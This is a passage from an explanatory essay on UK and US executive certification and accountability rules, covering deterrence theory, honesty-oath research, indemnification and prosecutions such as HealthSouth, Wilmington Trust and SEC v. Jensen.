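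| Ground for action | Who is exposed | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a conduct rule | Nearly all staff and directors | Negligence is enough for most rules | Unlimited fine; ban if unfit |
| Knowingly concerned in the firm's breach | Staff and directors | Knowledge of the facts | Unlimited fine; ban if unfit |
| Duty of responsibility (sections 66A and 66B) | Senior managers | No knowledge needed; failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine; ban if unfit |
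| Misleading a regulator (section 398) | Any person or company | Knowledge or recklessness | Unlimited fine |
| Causing a bank to fail (section 36) | Senior managers of banks and the largest investment firms | Awareness of the risk, with conduct far below the expected standard | Seven years in prison and an unlimited fine |

### Attestations

When UK supervisors find a weakness at a firm, they sometimes ask a named senior manager to sign an attestation about it. A bank's finance chief does not normally sign a personal certification of each return. In 2014 the FCA described four uses for attestations: a manager may have to promise to report a small risk if it grows, promise to complete a task by a set date, confirm that the firm has completed a task, or confirm this after internal audit or another reviewer has checked the work. In 2015 the Building Societies Association's *Our response to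 further consultation on strengthening accountability in banking* called attestations an "increasingly significant part" of individual accountability.

An attestation is much narrower than a Sarbanes-Oxley certification. The manager signs a statement about one specific matter, such as whether the bank has corrected a fault in its loan database, and can check the facts before signing. But the regulator has to know about a problem before it can ask for an attestation, and the letters are usually private, so investors and customers do not learn of them.

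No statute sets a penalty specifically for a false attestation. A manager who signed one dishonestly would break the conduct rule on integrity, and one who signed without checking would probably break the rule on skill and care. Section 398 might also apply, but only if the attestation answered a requirement under the Act rather than an informal request. The more practical effect is on the duty of responsibility, because a manager who has signed an attestation about a fault can hardly claim later that nobody had told her about it.

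### One wrong capital return

A hypothetical bank has £1.6 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The PRA requires it to hold capital equal to at least 11% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In its March return, the bank reports risk-weighted assets of £12.8 billion and therefore a capital ratio of 12.5%.

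The return is wrong because a contractor coded £4 billion of commercial property loans as a safer type when the bank moved its loan records to a new computer system in January. The loans count at 50% of their value instead of 100%. The correct total is £14.8 billion and the correct ratio is 10.8%, which is below the requirement.

Nobody lied, but the bank has broken the PRA's reporting rules, so the PRA can consider action under section 66B. The PRA starts with the bank's responsibilities map. The finance chief holds the prescribed responsibility for regulatory reporting. The chief operating officer was responsible for the new system, and the chief risk officer for how the bank classifies its loans. The PRA could pursue more than one of them, because the breach relates to activities that each of them managed. The head of regulatory reporting, who compiled the return, is not a senior manager,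 so she has no duty of responsibility. She does have to follow the conduct rules, and the bank could decline to renew the certificate it gave her.

The finance chief's defence would depend on what she did between January and March. Suppose she had asked for a comparison of the old and new loan codes, given the job to somebody experienced, and read an internal audit report that found no errors in a sample of loans. The PRA could still fine the bank, but it would struggle to name anything else a competent finance chief would have done.

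Suppose she did none of this. The bank's lending had grown slightly that quarter, yet its risk-weighted assets had fallen by about £2 billion, and she approved the return without asking why. Nobody had told her about the coding error, but the PRA would argue that a fall of that size should have prompted her to ask. Its case would be even stronger if internal audit had warned her in February that nobody had checked the codes, and she had put off the check until the summer to save £200,000.

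The UK test distinguishes a careful finance chief from a careless one. But if the same figures had gone into a US annual report, her certification that it contained no material misstatement would have been true in all three versions, because it covers only what she knew.

If she learned of the mistake in May, she would have to tell the PRA promptly. If she then let the firm submit the June return with the same codes, she would be giving the regulator figures she knew to be false, and section 398 would apply.

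### The changes of 2026

The government, the FCA and the PRA want to cut the regime's burden on firms by 50% while keeping individual accountability, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Most of the complaints they heard were about paperwork, especially the yearly certificates. Several firms also told the Treasury that personal accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This suggests executives take the liability seriously, although firms that wanted lighter rules had a reason to report this problem.

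On 22 April 2026, the regulators published the changes they could make without new legislation, in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) and the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026). Most took effect two days later. Removing duplicate certificates will cut the number of certification roles by around 15%, according to the FCA (2026). In *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026), the law firm CMS judged that these changes would fall well short of the 50% target.

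Firms now have up to six months to notify the regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps. If a bank moved regulatory reporting from its finance chief to its chief operating officer in February, the PRA's copy of the map could name the wrong person until August. The chief operating officer would still be the one liable, but the PRA would have to work that out from the bank's internal records.

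The other change gives a firm more time to replace a senior manager who leaves unexpectedly. The firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, where previously it had to obtain the approval within that time. The candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. CMS notes that the senior managers' conduct rules apply to these stand-ins. However, the duty of responsibility does not appear to cover them, because section 66A defines a senior manager as someone with a regulator's approval. An acting finance chief could oversee two quarterly returns before the regulator decides.

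The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The Treasury plans to take the Certification Regime out of statute and let the regulators decide what should replace it. It would also repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave those to the regulators' rules. The deadline for approving senior managers would fall from three months to two. For some senior jobs, firms would only have to vet the candidate themselves and then notify the regulator of the appointment. The Treasury has promised that people appointed this way will face the same requirements as other senior managers. Parliament would have to widen the definition of a senior manager to make that possible, because the current definition depends on approval.

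The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would make these changes, had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. It went to the House of Commons on 15 September and had reached committee stage there by 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). It still had to complete its remaining Commons stages and receive royal assent.

The regulators are already consulting on the rules they would make under the bill. The consultations opened on 22 October, with replies due by 22 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). If the bill passes, the FCA expects to settle its rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second. It estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend on complying with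 the regime. Senior managers would still be subject to the duty of responsibility.

The FCA concedes that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers have warned that letting firms appoint some senior managers by notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The regulators would also hear less about junior staff, because for most of these staff firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. If the head of regulatory reporting at the hypothetical bank had ignored a colleague's doubts about the loan codes and received a first written warning, the bank would probably not have to report her case.

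## Why would a signature deter a false statement?

Lying to investors was a crime long before Congress required executives to certify reports, and Ebbers received his 25-year sentence under the older statutes. A mandatory signature is worth having only if it adds something to those laws. It could raise the penalty an executive expects, make her knowledge easier to prove, force information to reach her before she signs, or make her feel bound to tell the truth. These four mechanisms lead to different predictions about the effects of a certification law.

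### What each channel predicts

Under the penalty channel, an executive weighs what she would gain from a false report against the punishment she expects. Her signature makes her easier to identify as a defendant, and section 906 makes a knowingly false certification punishable by prison. If deterrence works this way, false statements should be rarer where investigators are active, and rarer still after a well-publicised conviction. A certification law should have almost no effect in an industry where prosecutors never charge executives.

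A signature can deter a false statement by making guilt easier to prove in court. An executive who has certified that she read the report and evaluated the controls can't easily tell a jury that she left those tasks to others. If this effect matters, prosecutors should start winning cases without testimony from an insider like WorldCom's Scott Sullivan, using the certification as central evidence. If they still depend on cooperating witnesses, the signature has added little to their ability to prove guilt.

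The information channel works even when executives are honest. A finance chief who has to sign asks more questions first, and her staff look harder for the answers. Honest mistakes should therefore fall along with fraud, and companies should report a burst of corrections soon after the law takes effect, as a handful of companies did when the SEC demanded sworn statements in 2002. This channel should make no difference at a company like WorldCom, where the chief executive already knew the truth.

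If signing deters false statements by appealing to the signer's conscience, it should work from the first day, even if nobody enforces the law. The effect should depend on the wording and on when the person signs. It should also weaken with repetition, and a US finance chief now signs eight certifications a year.

A fall in the number of inaccurate accounts would fit all four channels, but many corrections with few convictions would suggest that the information channel is responsible.

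### The expected penalty

The penalty channel can be written as a comparison. A false statement pays if

*G* > *p*(detection) × *p*(charge) × *p*(proof) × *S*

*G* is the signer's gain. The probabilities are that somebody detects the falsehood, that the authorities then charge an individual and not only the company, and that they then prove she knew. *S* is the penalty, expressed as the sum she would pay to avoid it.

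In the Denver contract example, the software company's finance chief could read the saleswoman's email and still certify the false profit in the quarterly report. Doing so would add $2 million to the value of the finance chief's bonus and shares. The figures in this example are invented.

| Situation | Detection | Charge | Proof | Penalty *S* | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 50% | $20 million | $600,000 |
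| Penalty doubled | 30% | 20% | 50% | $40 million | $1.2 million |
| Individuals rarely charged | 30% | 1% | 50% | $20 million | $30,000 |
| Rarely charged, penalty doubled | 30% | 1% | 50% | $40 million | $60,000 |
| Signature makes charge and proof likelier | 30% | 40% | 70% | $20 million | $1.68 million |
| The same, with better detection | 40% | 40% | 70% | $20 million | $2.24 million |

The expected penalty exceeds her $2 million gain only in the last case. When prosecutors charge an individual in one detected case out of a hundred, doubling the penalty adds $30,000 to the expected penalty, which she would hardly notice. At that rate, deterring her by severity alone would take a penalty as bad for her as losing more than $1.3 billion, and no prison sentence is that severe. Raising the chance of a charge from 1% to 20% multiplies the expected penalty by twenty without lengthening any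 sentence.

A statutory maximum is also a poor guide to *S*, because the actual sentence can be far lower. W. Scott Harkonen, the former chief executive of the drug company InterMune, had the company issue a press release that misrepresented a failed clinical trial as a success. A jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2009. Prosecutors asked for 10 years in prison, but the judge gave him probation and a fine, according to Cook (2023), in *InterMune, Inc., and Roche Holdings, Inc. v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D*.

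The formula leaves out what she loses as soon as the falsehood comes to light, before anyone charges her. If that would cost her a job and a reputation worth $5 million, a 30% chance of detection raises her expected loss from $600,000 to $2.1 million, and the lie no longer pays. But she would probably lose the job whether or not she had signed anything, and the effect of a certification law is only the deterrence it adds to what she would face anyway.

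### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both give an expected sentence of one year. To compare policies, Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of probability and penalty constant and ask which mix is better. Research on crime suggests that people do not treat doubling the probability as equal to doubling the penalty.

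In his review *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Three found no deterrent effect from the threat of harsher punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending did not drop measurably at 18, when young people start to face adult courts. A national survey found that young men who reached the adult age put the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

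The other two studies found an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. In the other study, a randomised trial on people who had not paid court fines, the threat of an imminent and nearly certain short spell in jail made many of them pay. Nagin concludes that the first months of a sentence deter far more than extra years added to an already long one.

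He adds that detection matters so much partly because being caught has its own consequences, such as disgrace and the loss of a career, which may be worse than anything a court imposes. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a later review, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

None of these studies was about executives. A finance chief has more to lose than a young car thief and is probably better at estimating risks, so a long sentence might frighten her more. Street crime and fraud can also respond differently to policing. In one case from Nagin's review, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, and robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, presumably because police patrols had never done much to prevent it. For a company filing, an auditor or a supervisor who checks the figures plays the role of the patrol.

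The evidence that certainty of punishment deters offending supports audits and inspections better than it supports signatures. Nagin stresses that this evidence is almost entirely about the chance of being caught, not what happens afterwards. A signature by itself does little to catch anyone. It mostly raises the chances of charge and proof, on which the deterrence literature offers little evidence.

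### Does signing make people more honest?

For several years the best-known evidence for the conscience channel was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, which reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In its first experiment, 101 students did a paid task and then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. A third signed at the top, a third at the bottom, and a third not at all. Those who signed at the top claimed much less, by about one standard deviation. A second experiment, with 60 students, had a similar but smaller result. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom.

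Larger tests did not replicate the finding. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), the five original authors and two other researchers reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. One repeated the first student experiment with 1,235 people and found a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The other five used dice and word puzzles and found no effect either.

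Then the insurance data turned out to be fake. According to the research-fraud blog Data Colada, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and none had driven more than 50,000. Real mileages cluster around a typical value. A random number generator produces an even spread with a sharp cutoff, like the one in the data. Half of the customers' starting mileages were also near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper in 2021. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later questioned the data from the first student experiment.

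The collapse of this paper is weaker evidence against certification than it looks, because the dispute was mainly about where people sign. Whether signing is better than not signing has had less attention. Kristal and colleagues' dice study included people who signed nothing and found no difference between them and those who signed at the bottom. In the experiment in *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top over-reported their results, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. That difference is large, but it would be much smaller if three or four people had behaved differently.

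*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence. In the study, 21,506 people in the UK and the US earned money in an online sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of it as a tax that went to the Red Cross. Nobody checked the reports or punished false ones. One group of 953 took no oath, while the others each agreed to one of 21 oaths by ticking a box or retyping the text.

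*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, a 2024 preprint, reports how 21 different oaths affected the share of their income that people declared. On average, people declared 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% with one. Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect, of between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the exact act, with a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", and cut the share of people who lied from 31.3% to 18.5%. The second most effective stated that misreporting was forbidden. Swearing "upon my honor" made no clear difference, and neither did appeals to trust or to the signer's good character. People were slightly more honest if they took the oath just before reporting rather than before the task.

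These results have limits. The plain oath, which only promised honest information in the study, did not do significantly better than no oath, but none of the more elaborate oaths did significantly better than the plain one after correction for multiple comparisons. The stakes were also tiny. The average participant owed about 24 pence in tax, and lying reduced the total collected by £738, or 14.2% of the amount due. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, the behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi, who was not involved in the study, said that researchers still need to test the effective oaths in the field. Earlier experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also found only a small average effect, and in one the oath made people more dishonest.

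If the result on wording does carry over, the parts of the US certification that name particular acts, such as "I have reviewed this report" and "I have evaluated the controls", should work better than the section 906 statement that a report "fully complies" with a statute. That statement is closer to the general promises that did less well.

An experiment on future managers gives reason to doubt that even a well-worded oath would have stopped Ebbers. For *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021) recruited students from a leading French business school. Each student saw a die roll, reported it to a partner, and could earn more by lying. All 63 students asked to sign a solemn oath did so.

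When a lie gained the student 30 cents and cost the partner €1.50, a third of the students lied without an oath, and the oath cut such lies by about 70%. When a lie gained both of them €3, 79% lied without an oath, and the oath made no significant difference. An executive who inflates a quarter's profit can easily believe that she is protecting her staff and shareholders, so her lie may feel like one that benefits everyone involved. The experiment can't show whether the students were swayed by their partner's gain or by their own, which was ten times as large as in the first case. Either explanation weakens the case for certification, because executives have both motives.

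The effect of a signature on the signer's conscience therefore seems to be real but weak, and weakest when the stakes are high. It may do more good further down the company, because a sales manager with little to gain from a colleague's side deal is more like the participants in these experiments than a finance chief with $2 million at stake is.

### Ways to avoid the penalty

An executive can lower her expected penalty without becoming more truthful, most simply by learning as little as possible, which makes it harder to prove she knew a statement was false. A law-review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* (2003), called the new certifications "redundant and largely ineffectual" and urged Congress to make recklessness enough for a criminal conviction, so that executives would have a reason to check their figures.

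The usual reply is that wilful blindness already counts as knowledge. That covers an executive who suspects something, but not one who is sincerely incurious and has the controls tested on paper. The British duty of responsibility does cover her, which is the clearest advantage of the UK approach. Extending US criminal liability to recklessness would also cover some of these executives, but it would expose honest ones who misjudged a warning.

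An executive can also collect signatures from subordinates and present them as proof that she took care. This may protect an executive who was merely careless, but it is dangerous for one who is lying, because everyone who signed is a potential witness to what the executive was told, and some of them will want to save themselves. Much depends on the wording of the forms. A division head can sign "my figures are accurate" without thinking, but she will know whether the statement "I have confirmed the terms of every contract above $5 million with the customer" is true.

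A company may also try to put forward a junior signer, who takes the blame for a report that more powerful people wrote. The junior signer has good reason to be truthful but little power to make others answer questions, so they can't reliably find out whether the report is true. Both the US and the UK address this by naming the responsible office in the rules. If a statute let a company choose any "authorised representative", the company could again choose someone junior.

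### Who pays the fine and the lawyers?

If the company or its insurer pays the penalty, *S* shrinks. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) allows a company to reimburse an officer for legal costs, settlements and fines if she acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to believe that her conduct was unlawful. The company may pay her lawyers in advance, provided she promises to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify. It may also buy her insurance against liabilities that it could not itself reimburse.

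UK law is stricter about penalties. *Directors' liabilities*, a chapter of the Companies Act 2006, bars a company from reimbursing a director for a criminal fine or a regulator's penalty, but allows it to buy insurance for its directors. The FCA's *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties* (2019) is stricter still for financial firms, which may not pay an FCA fine for a current or former employee or director, or arrange insurance against one. They may insure the cost of defending a case brought by the FCA.

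In the US, these protections largely do not apply in the cases that matter most. Nobody can serve an officer's prison sentence for her, and an officer convicted of knowingly certifying a false report will struggle to show good faith. For example, InterMune's insurers paid for most of Harkonen's defence and the company paid the rest, but after his conviction the insurers relied on an exclusion for deliberate fraud and made the company repay part of the money. In 2023 the Delaware court held that the company did not have to indemnify him, even though President Trump had pardoned him in 2021. In civil cases, the SEC normally makes a defendant who settles promise not to recover the penalty from the company or an insurer.

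Deterrence weakens more when someone else pays an executive's defence costs than when someone else pays the fines, and neither the US nor the UK has stopped this. Harkonen challenged his conviction in seven ways over nine years, with what the judge called "top-tier lawyers". He lost every time, but many defendants with such lawyers don't. Paying defence costs in advance therefore makes wrongdoing less likely to be proved, as well as reducing what an executive pays if charged. Harkonen's policy excluded fraud only after a judgment or other final ruling, so an executive with similar cover who settles without one may never have to repay the money.

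Abolishing this protection would be a mistake, though. Innocent executives need lawyers too, and one who had to pay for her own might settle a baseless case. Law Journal Newsletters (2012) makes this argument for indemnity and adds that unprotected officers may avoid bold business decisions. The UK compromise, which allows executives' defence costs to be covered but not their fines, seems about right.

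### Over-caution and people who refuse the job

Honest signers also face some risk, because a regulator may mistake an error for a lie or hold them responsible for something they could not have prevented. Raising *S* therefore frightens honest signers as well as dishonest ones. They may respond by filling a report with so many warnings that readers can't tell which ones matter, or by delaying it while lawyers remove every definite sentence. A fixed certification text stops officers from hedging the certification, but they can still hedge the report. Lawmakers can reduce the temptation to hedge by limiting liability to material facts and by judging forecasts on whether the signer honestly believed them. They can also require specific figures in a set format, which leaves less room for padding.

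The remaining worry is that good candidates will turn down the job. UK companies sometimes offer indemnity partly to make directors easier to recruit, according to i-law's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Directors Liability*. Several financial firms told the Treasury that the senior managers regime put off candidates from abroad. How much this matters depends on how often honest executives are punished by mistake. Suppose again that a finance chief would value avoiding the penalty at $20 million. If she were honest and had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being wrongly punished, the expected cost would be $20,000, which a large company could easily add to her pay. At 1 in 50, it would be $400,000, and cautious candidates would start to turn down the job.

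A candidate for an executive job who expects to lie is more likely to be punished than an honest one, so liability should put off dishonest candidates more. Certification has this advantage only as long as investigators can tell the two apart. If they can't, the people most willing to sign will be those who worry least about what they are signing.

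## Who has been punished for a false Sarbanes-Oxley certification?

Very few executives have been punished for a false certification. The best-known convictions under section 906 came from guilty pleas at one company, HealthSouth, whose chief executive was acquitted at trial. A jury later convicted a bank's finance chief, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The SEC does not have to prove a crime, but it has seldom treated a false certification as more than an extra charge in a fraud case. An executive whose company has to correct its accounts is far more likely to lose her job than to face a certification charge.

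### HealthSouth

HealthSouth ran surgery centres and rehabilitation clinics from Birmingham, Alabama. From about 1997 its profits fell short of what Wall Street analysts expected, and its managers called the shortfall "the hole". According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*, senior officers told the accounting staff what profit they needed, and a group that called itself "the family" met to choose false entries to fill the hole. Its members varied the amounts from one clinic to the next and kept false additions to property below the size at which the auditors asked questions.

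Sarbanes-Oxley became law on 30 July 2002. In August, according to the charges, the senior officers and Smith, the finance chief, discussed the need for him to sign a false certification. He and the chief executive signed on 14 August. The quarterly report they certified overstated profits for the year to date by more than $150 million and assets by more than $1 billion. The new offence carried a maximum sentence of 20 years but did not deter them, perhaps because the assets were already overstated when it became law, and an officer who refused to sign would have had to explain the discrepancy.

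Smith went to the authorities in March 2003. According to a University of Wollongong account of the fraud, he realised it was about to come out and knew the penalties under the new Act. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and false certification, becoming the first person convicted under section 906. By June 2005, at least 17 former HealthSouth officers had agreed to plead guilty to various crimes, including all five of the company's former finance chiefs.

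Their sentences varied widely. Smith got 27 months in prison and forfeited $1.5 million, the harshest sentence in the case up to then, according to JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005). Prosecutors had asked for five years and said he would have deserved more if he had not come forward. Another former executive got probation the same day, and the judge acknowledged the wide range, according to the Associated Press's *HealthSouth whistle-blower gets jail and $1.5 million fine* (2005). William Owens, another of the finance chiefs, got five years, according to Wade on Birmingham's *Birmingham’s Biggest Crooks* (2009). Smith's treatment gives other finance chiefs little encouragement to confess to a similar fraud.

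Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the Act. His trial began in January 2005. The defence said that the company's finance chiefs had run the fraud without his knowledge and were blaming him to shorten their own sentences. In June, on the 21st day of deliberations, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

Three months before Scrushy's acquittal, another jury convicted Ebbers of WorldCom's fraud. Prosecutors in that case had one finance chief as their main witness and brought no certification charge. Scrushy's prosecutors had five finance chiefs and a signed certification. If a signature made knowledge much easier to prove, it should have helped them. But nobody disputed that Scrushy had signed. The jury had to decide whether he knew the report was false, and to convict him it had to believe witnesses who had admitted to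 lying for years.

Scrushy was penalized in other cases. He settled the SEC's accounting fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and a jury convicted him of bribery in an unrelated case, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth executive sentenced to 5 months in prison* (2010). In 2009 an Alabama judge in a shareholders' suit applied the lower civil standard of proof, found that he had taken part in the fraud, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

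### Why prosecutors charge fraud instead

There seems to be no official count of section 906 cases. The charge appears in later indictments, sometimes on unusual facts. In one case, prosecutors alleged that a company's report included a certification in the name of a finance chief who had not signed it and was not doing the job. But most prosecutions for false accounts rely on securities fraud, wire fraud or older laws against false filings.

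One reason is that section 906 saves a prosecutor very little work. She has to prove that the report was false or deficient and that the officer knew it, and if she can prove both, she can usually prove fraud too. If Ebbers had also faced a certification charge, it would probably have been one more guilty count, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Lawyers concluded from Scrushy's acquittal that prosecutors should bring fewer charges so that jurors can concentrate on the most serious ones.

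Fraud charges can also apply to more people. Section 906 covers the officers who certify, but a whole accounting department made HealthSouth's false entries. The first HealthSouth official convicted by a jury was Hannibal Crumpler, a former division controller, who was found guilty of conspiracy and of making false statements to auditors.

In the same Act, Congress created a broader securities fraud offence, section 1348 of Title 18. According to Akin Gump (2007), Congress meant it to be "more general and less technical" than earlier laws. The maximum sentence is 25 years, five more than for a wilfully false certification. Prosecutors hardly used the offence at first, partly because they could not apply it to conduct from before the Act, but they now use it regularly. TRAC's *Securities fraud*, which draws on federal court data, shows 25 prosecutions and 11 convictions under section 1348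 in fiscal 2026 up to June.

### A banker's conviction and what "past due" meant

Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, lent heavily to property developers before the 2008 crisis. Its loans typically lasted two or three years, with interest due every month and the principal due at the end. When a loan reached its end date unpaid, the bank often extended it. The bank did not count the loan as "past due" as long as the borrower kept paying interest and an extension was in progress. This mattered little until 2009, when many developers could not repay. At the end of that year, the bank reported $8.5 million of the $296.6 million in such loans as past due.

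Prosecutors charged Wilmington Trust's president, finance chief, credit chief and controller with fraud and false reporting. The finance chief, David Gibson, also faced three counts of false certification. In 2018 a jury convicted all four on every count, and each received a prison sentence of several years, according to Schmidt's *Former Wilmington Trust execs win appeal of fraud and conspiracy convictions*.

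The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, overturned the convictions in 2021. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Robert V.A. Harra, Jr*, depended on the meaning of the SEC's instruction to report loans that were "contractually past due". The bank's contracts let it extend a loan repeatedly without telling the borrower, so a reasonable reader could conclude that a loan under extension was not past due. Another federal bank regulator had published guidance that supported this reading. The court held that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, prosecutors must prove the statement false under every objectively reasonable interpretation of the requirement, which the prosecutors conceded they could not do.

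The court therefore ordered acquittals on the false-statement and certification counts. It sent the conspiracy and securities fraud counts back for a possible retrial on another theory, that the executives had extended loans in bulk to hide the bank's condition. The US Attorney declined to retry the executives, citing violent crime, overdose deaths and domestic terrorism as competing priorities, according to Possley, who wrote up the case for a registry of exonerations.

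The executives might have meant to mislead, but a person who believes she is lying commits no false-statement offence if what she says is true. So if a regulator does not define a term, an executive can choose the convenient definition and certify the result. Prosecutors could have argued that the reports still did not fairly present the bank's condition. However, they had based the certification counts on the same disputed loan figures as the other charges, so the court never had to decide whether that argument would work.

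### How the SEC uses the rule

The SEC only has to prove that a violation was more likely than not, so it could in theory bring far more cases than prosecutors do. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) is the first systematic study of how the SEC has enforced Rule 13a-14, which implements section 302. It found that enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent".

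*Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. In more than 20 years, it has apparently brought only one case that accused an officer of a knowingly false certification and nothing else, and it has never brought a standalone case for a negligent one. Most defendants in certification cases ran very small listed companies.

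In 2007 the lawyer Robert Zito reviewed the first five years of cases and concluded that the SEC alleged fraud and then "piled on" the certification charge (Zito, in *SOX 302 Certifications*). One of his examples was Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company whose senior executives had allegedly exploited a loophole in Medicare payments and concealed it from investors. They had all signed internal sub-certifications, which evidently did not prevent the alleged misconduct. Zito found no case in which the SEC had relied on a false sub-certification.

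In an early exception, the SEC alleged in a complaint that a chief executive named Kushner had signed both the report and the certification without reading either. Posner pointed out in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* that the SEC could bring the same charge in much less serious cases. It would only have to show that the executive had not done what he certified, not that he knew about any false figure.

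Certifications have also done little to prove knowledge in shareholder lawsuits. Two federal appeals courts held, in 2006 and 2007, that an inaccurate certification does not by itself support a strong inference of fraud. Shareholders must also point to warning signs that the officer should have noticed. The first court reasoned, soundly, that otherwise every accounting error at a listed company would be enough to allege fraud.

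### *SEC v. Jensen*

The most important ruling on the civil rule came in a case about Basin Water, a small water-treatment company in California. Basin went public in 2006 and later had to restate its results for 2006 and 2007. In 2011 the SEC sued its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and former finance chief, Thomas Tekulve. The SEC alleged that Basin had recorded sales that were not final and had in effect lent buyers money it had no reason to expect back.

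The trial judge found for both men. He held that Rule 13a-14 required officers to sign a certification but did not make a false one a violation, and that section 304 required them to repay bonuses only if the misconduct was their own. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected both readings in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016) and ordered a jury trial. It reasoned that to certify something means to vouch for it, and that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". A false certification is therefore a separate violation, even if the SEC cannot prove fraud.

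The court based its ruling on bonuses on the open wording of section 304 and on its legislative history. An earlier House bill would have required misconduct by the officer, but Congress did not enact that version. The Fifth Circuit also overturned a judge's refusal to order repayment in a 2017 case against the chief executive of Life Partners (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2018).

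The majority in *Jensen* did not decide how much fault a false certification requires. One of the three judges, Bea, would have required at least recklessness, according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement*. Steinberg and Steinberg maintain that negligence is enough and call such cases "low hanging fruit", but a finance chief with good lawyers could contest the negligence standard, and the SEC may prefer not to risk a ruling against it.

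Both men settled in September 2017, before the case reached a jury, without admitting or denying the allegations. Jensen agreed to pay a $130,000 fine, repay $1,551,077 under section 304 and accept a three-year ban on running a listed company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al* (2017). The court ordered Tekulve to pay the same fine and repay $1,200, and banned him for one year. Jensen's repayment was about twelve times his fine, so section 304 may matter more to a well-paid executive than the penalty for the certification itself.

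### After 2008

Critics of certification usually point to the financial crisis. Executives of banks that failed or needed rescuing had certified their banks' reports, often only months earlier, yet no conviction for falsely certifying those reports seems to have survived. Gibson's conviction is the closest to an exception.

Lehman Brothers is the hardest case to explain away. Near the end of a quarter, the investment bank would hand over securities for cash and agree to buy them back a few days later. This was borrowing in substance, but Lehman recorded it as a sale, under a scheme it called Repo 105, and used the cash to pay down other debts. By mid-2008 the scheme made its balance sheet look about $50 billion smaller. The finance chief, Erin Callan, knew about Repo 105 and was uncomfortable with it, according to Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011), which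 discusses the report of Lehman's bankruptcy examiner. The examiner thought there were plausible claims against her for breach of duty and for not telling the board, but the claim he saw over the accounting itself was for professional malpractice by the auditor, Ernst & Young.

An executive whose auditor has accepted an accounting treatment can argue that she believed it was correct. Lehman also had a law firm's opinion that the transactions counted as sales under English law. Such advice is not a complete defence, but no prosecutor tried to persuade a jury that Lehman's executives knew the accounting was wrong despite it.

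Executives at many other banks may not have lied. They overestimated what mortgage securities were worth, and some kept much of their own wealth in their bank's shares until it collapsed, which looks more like bad judgment than fraud. A valuation is also partly an opinion, so it is harder to prove false than a cash balance.

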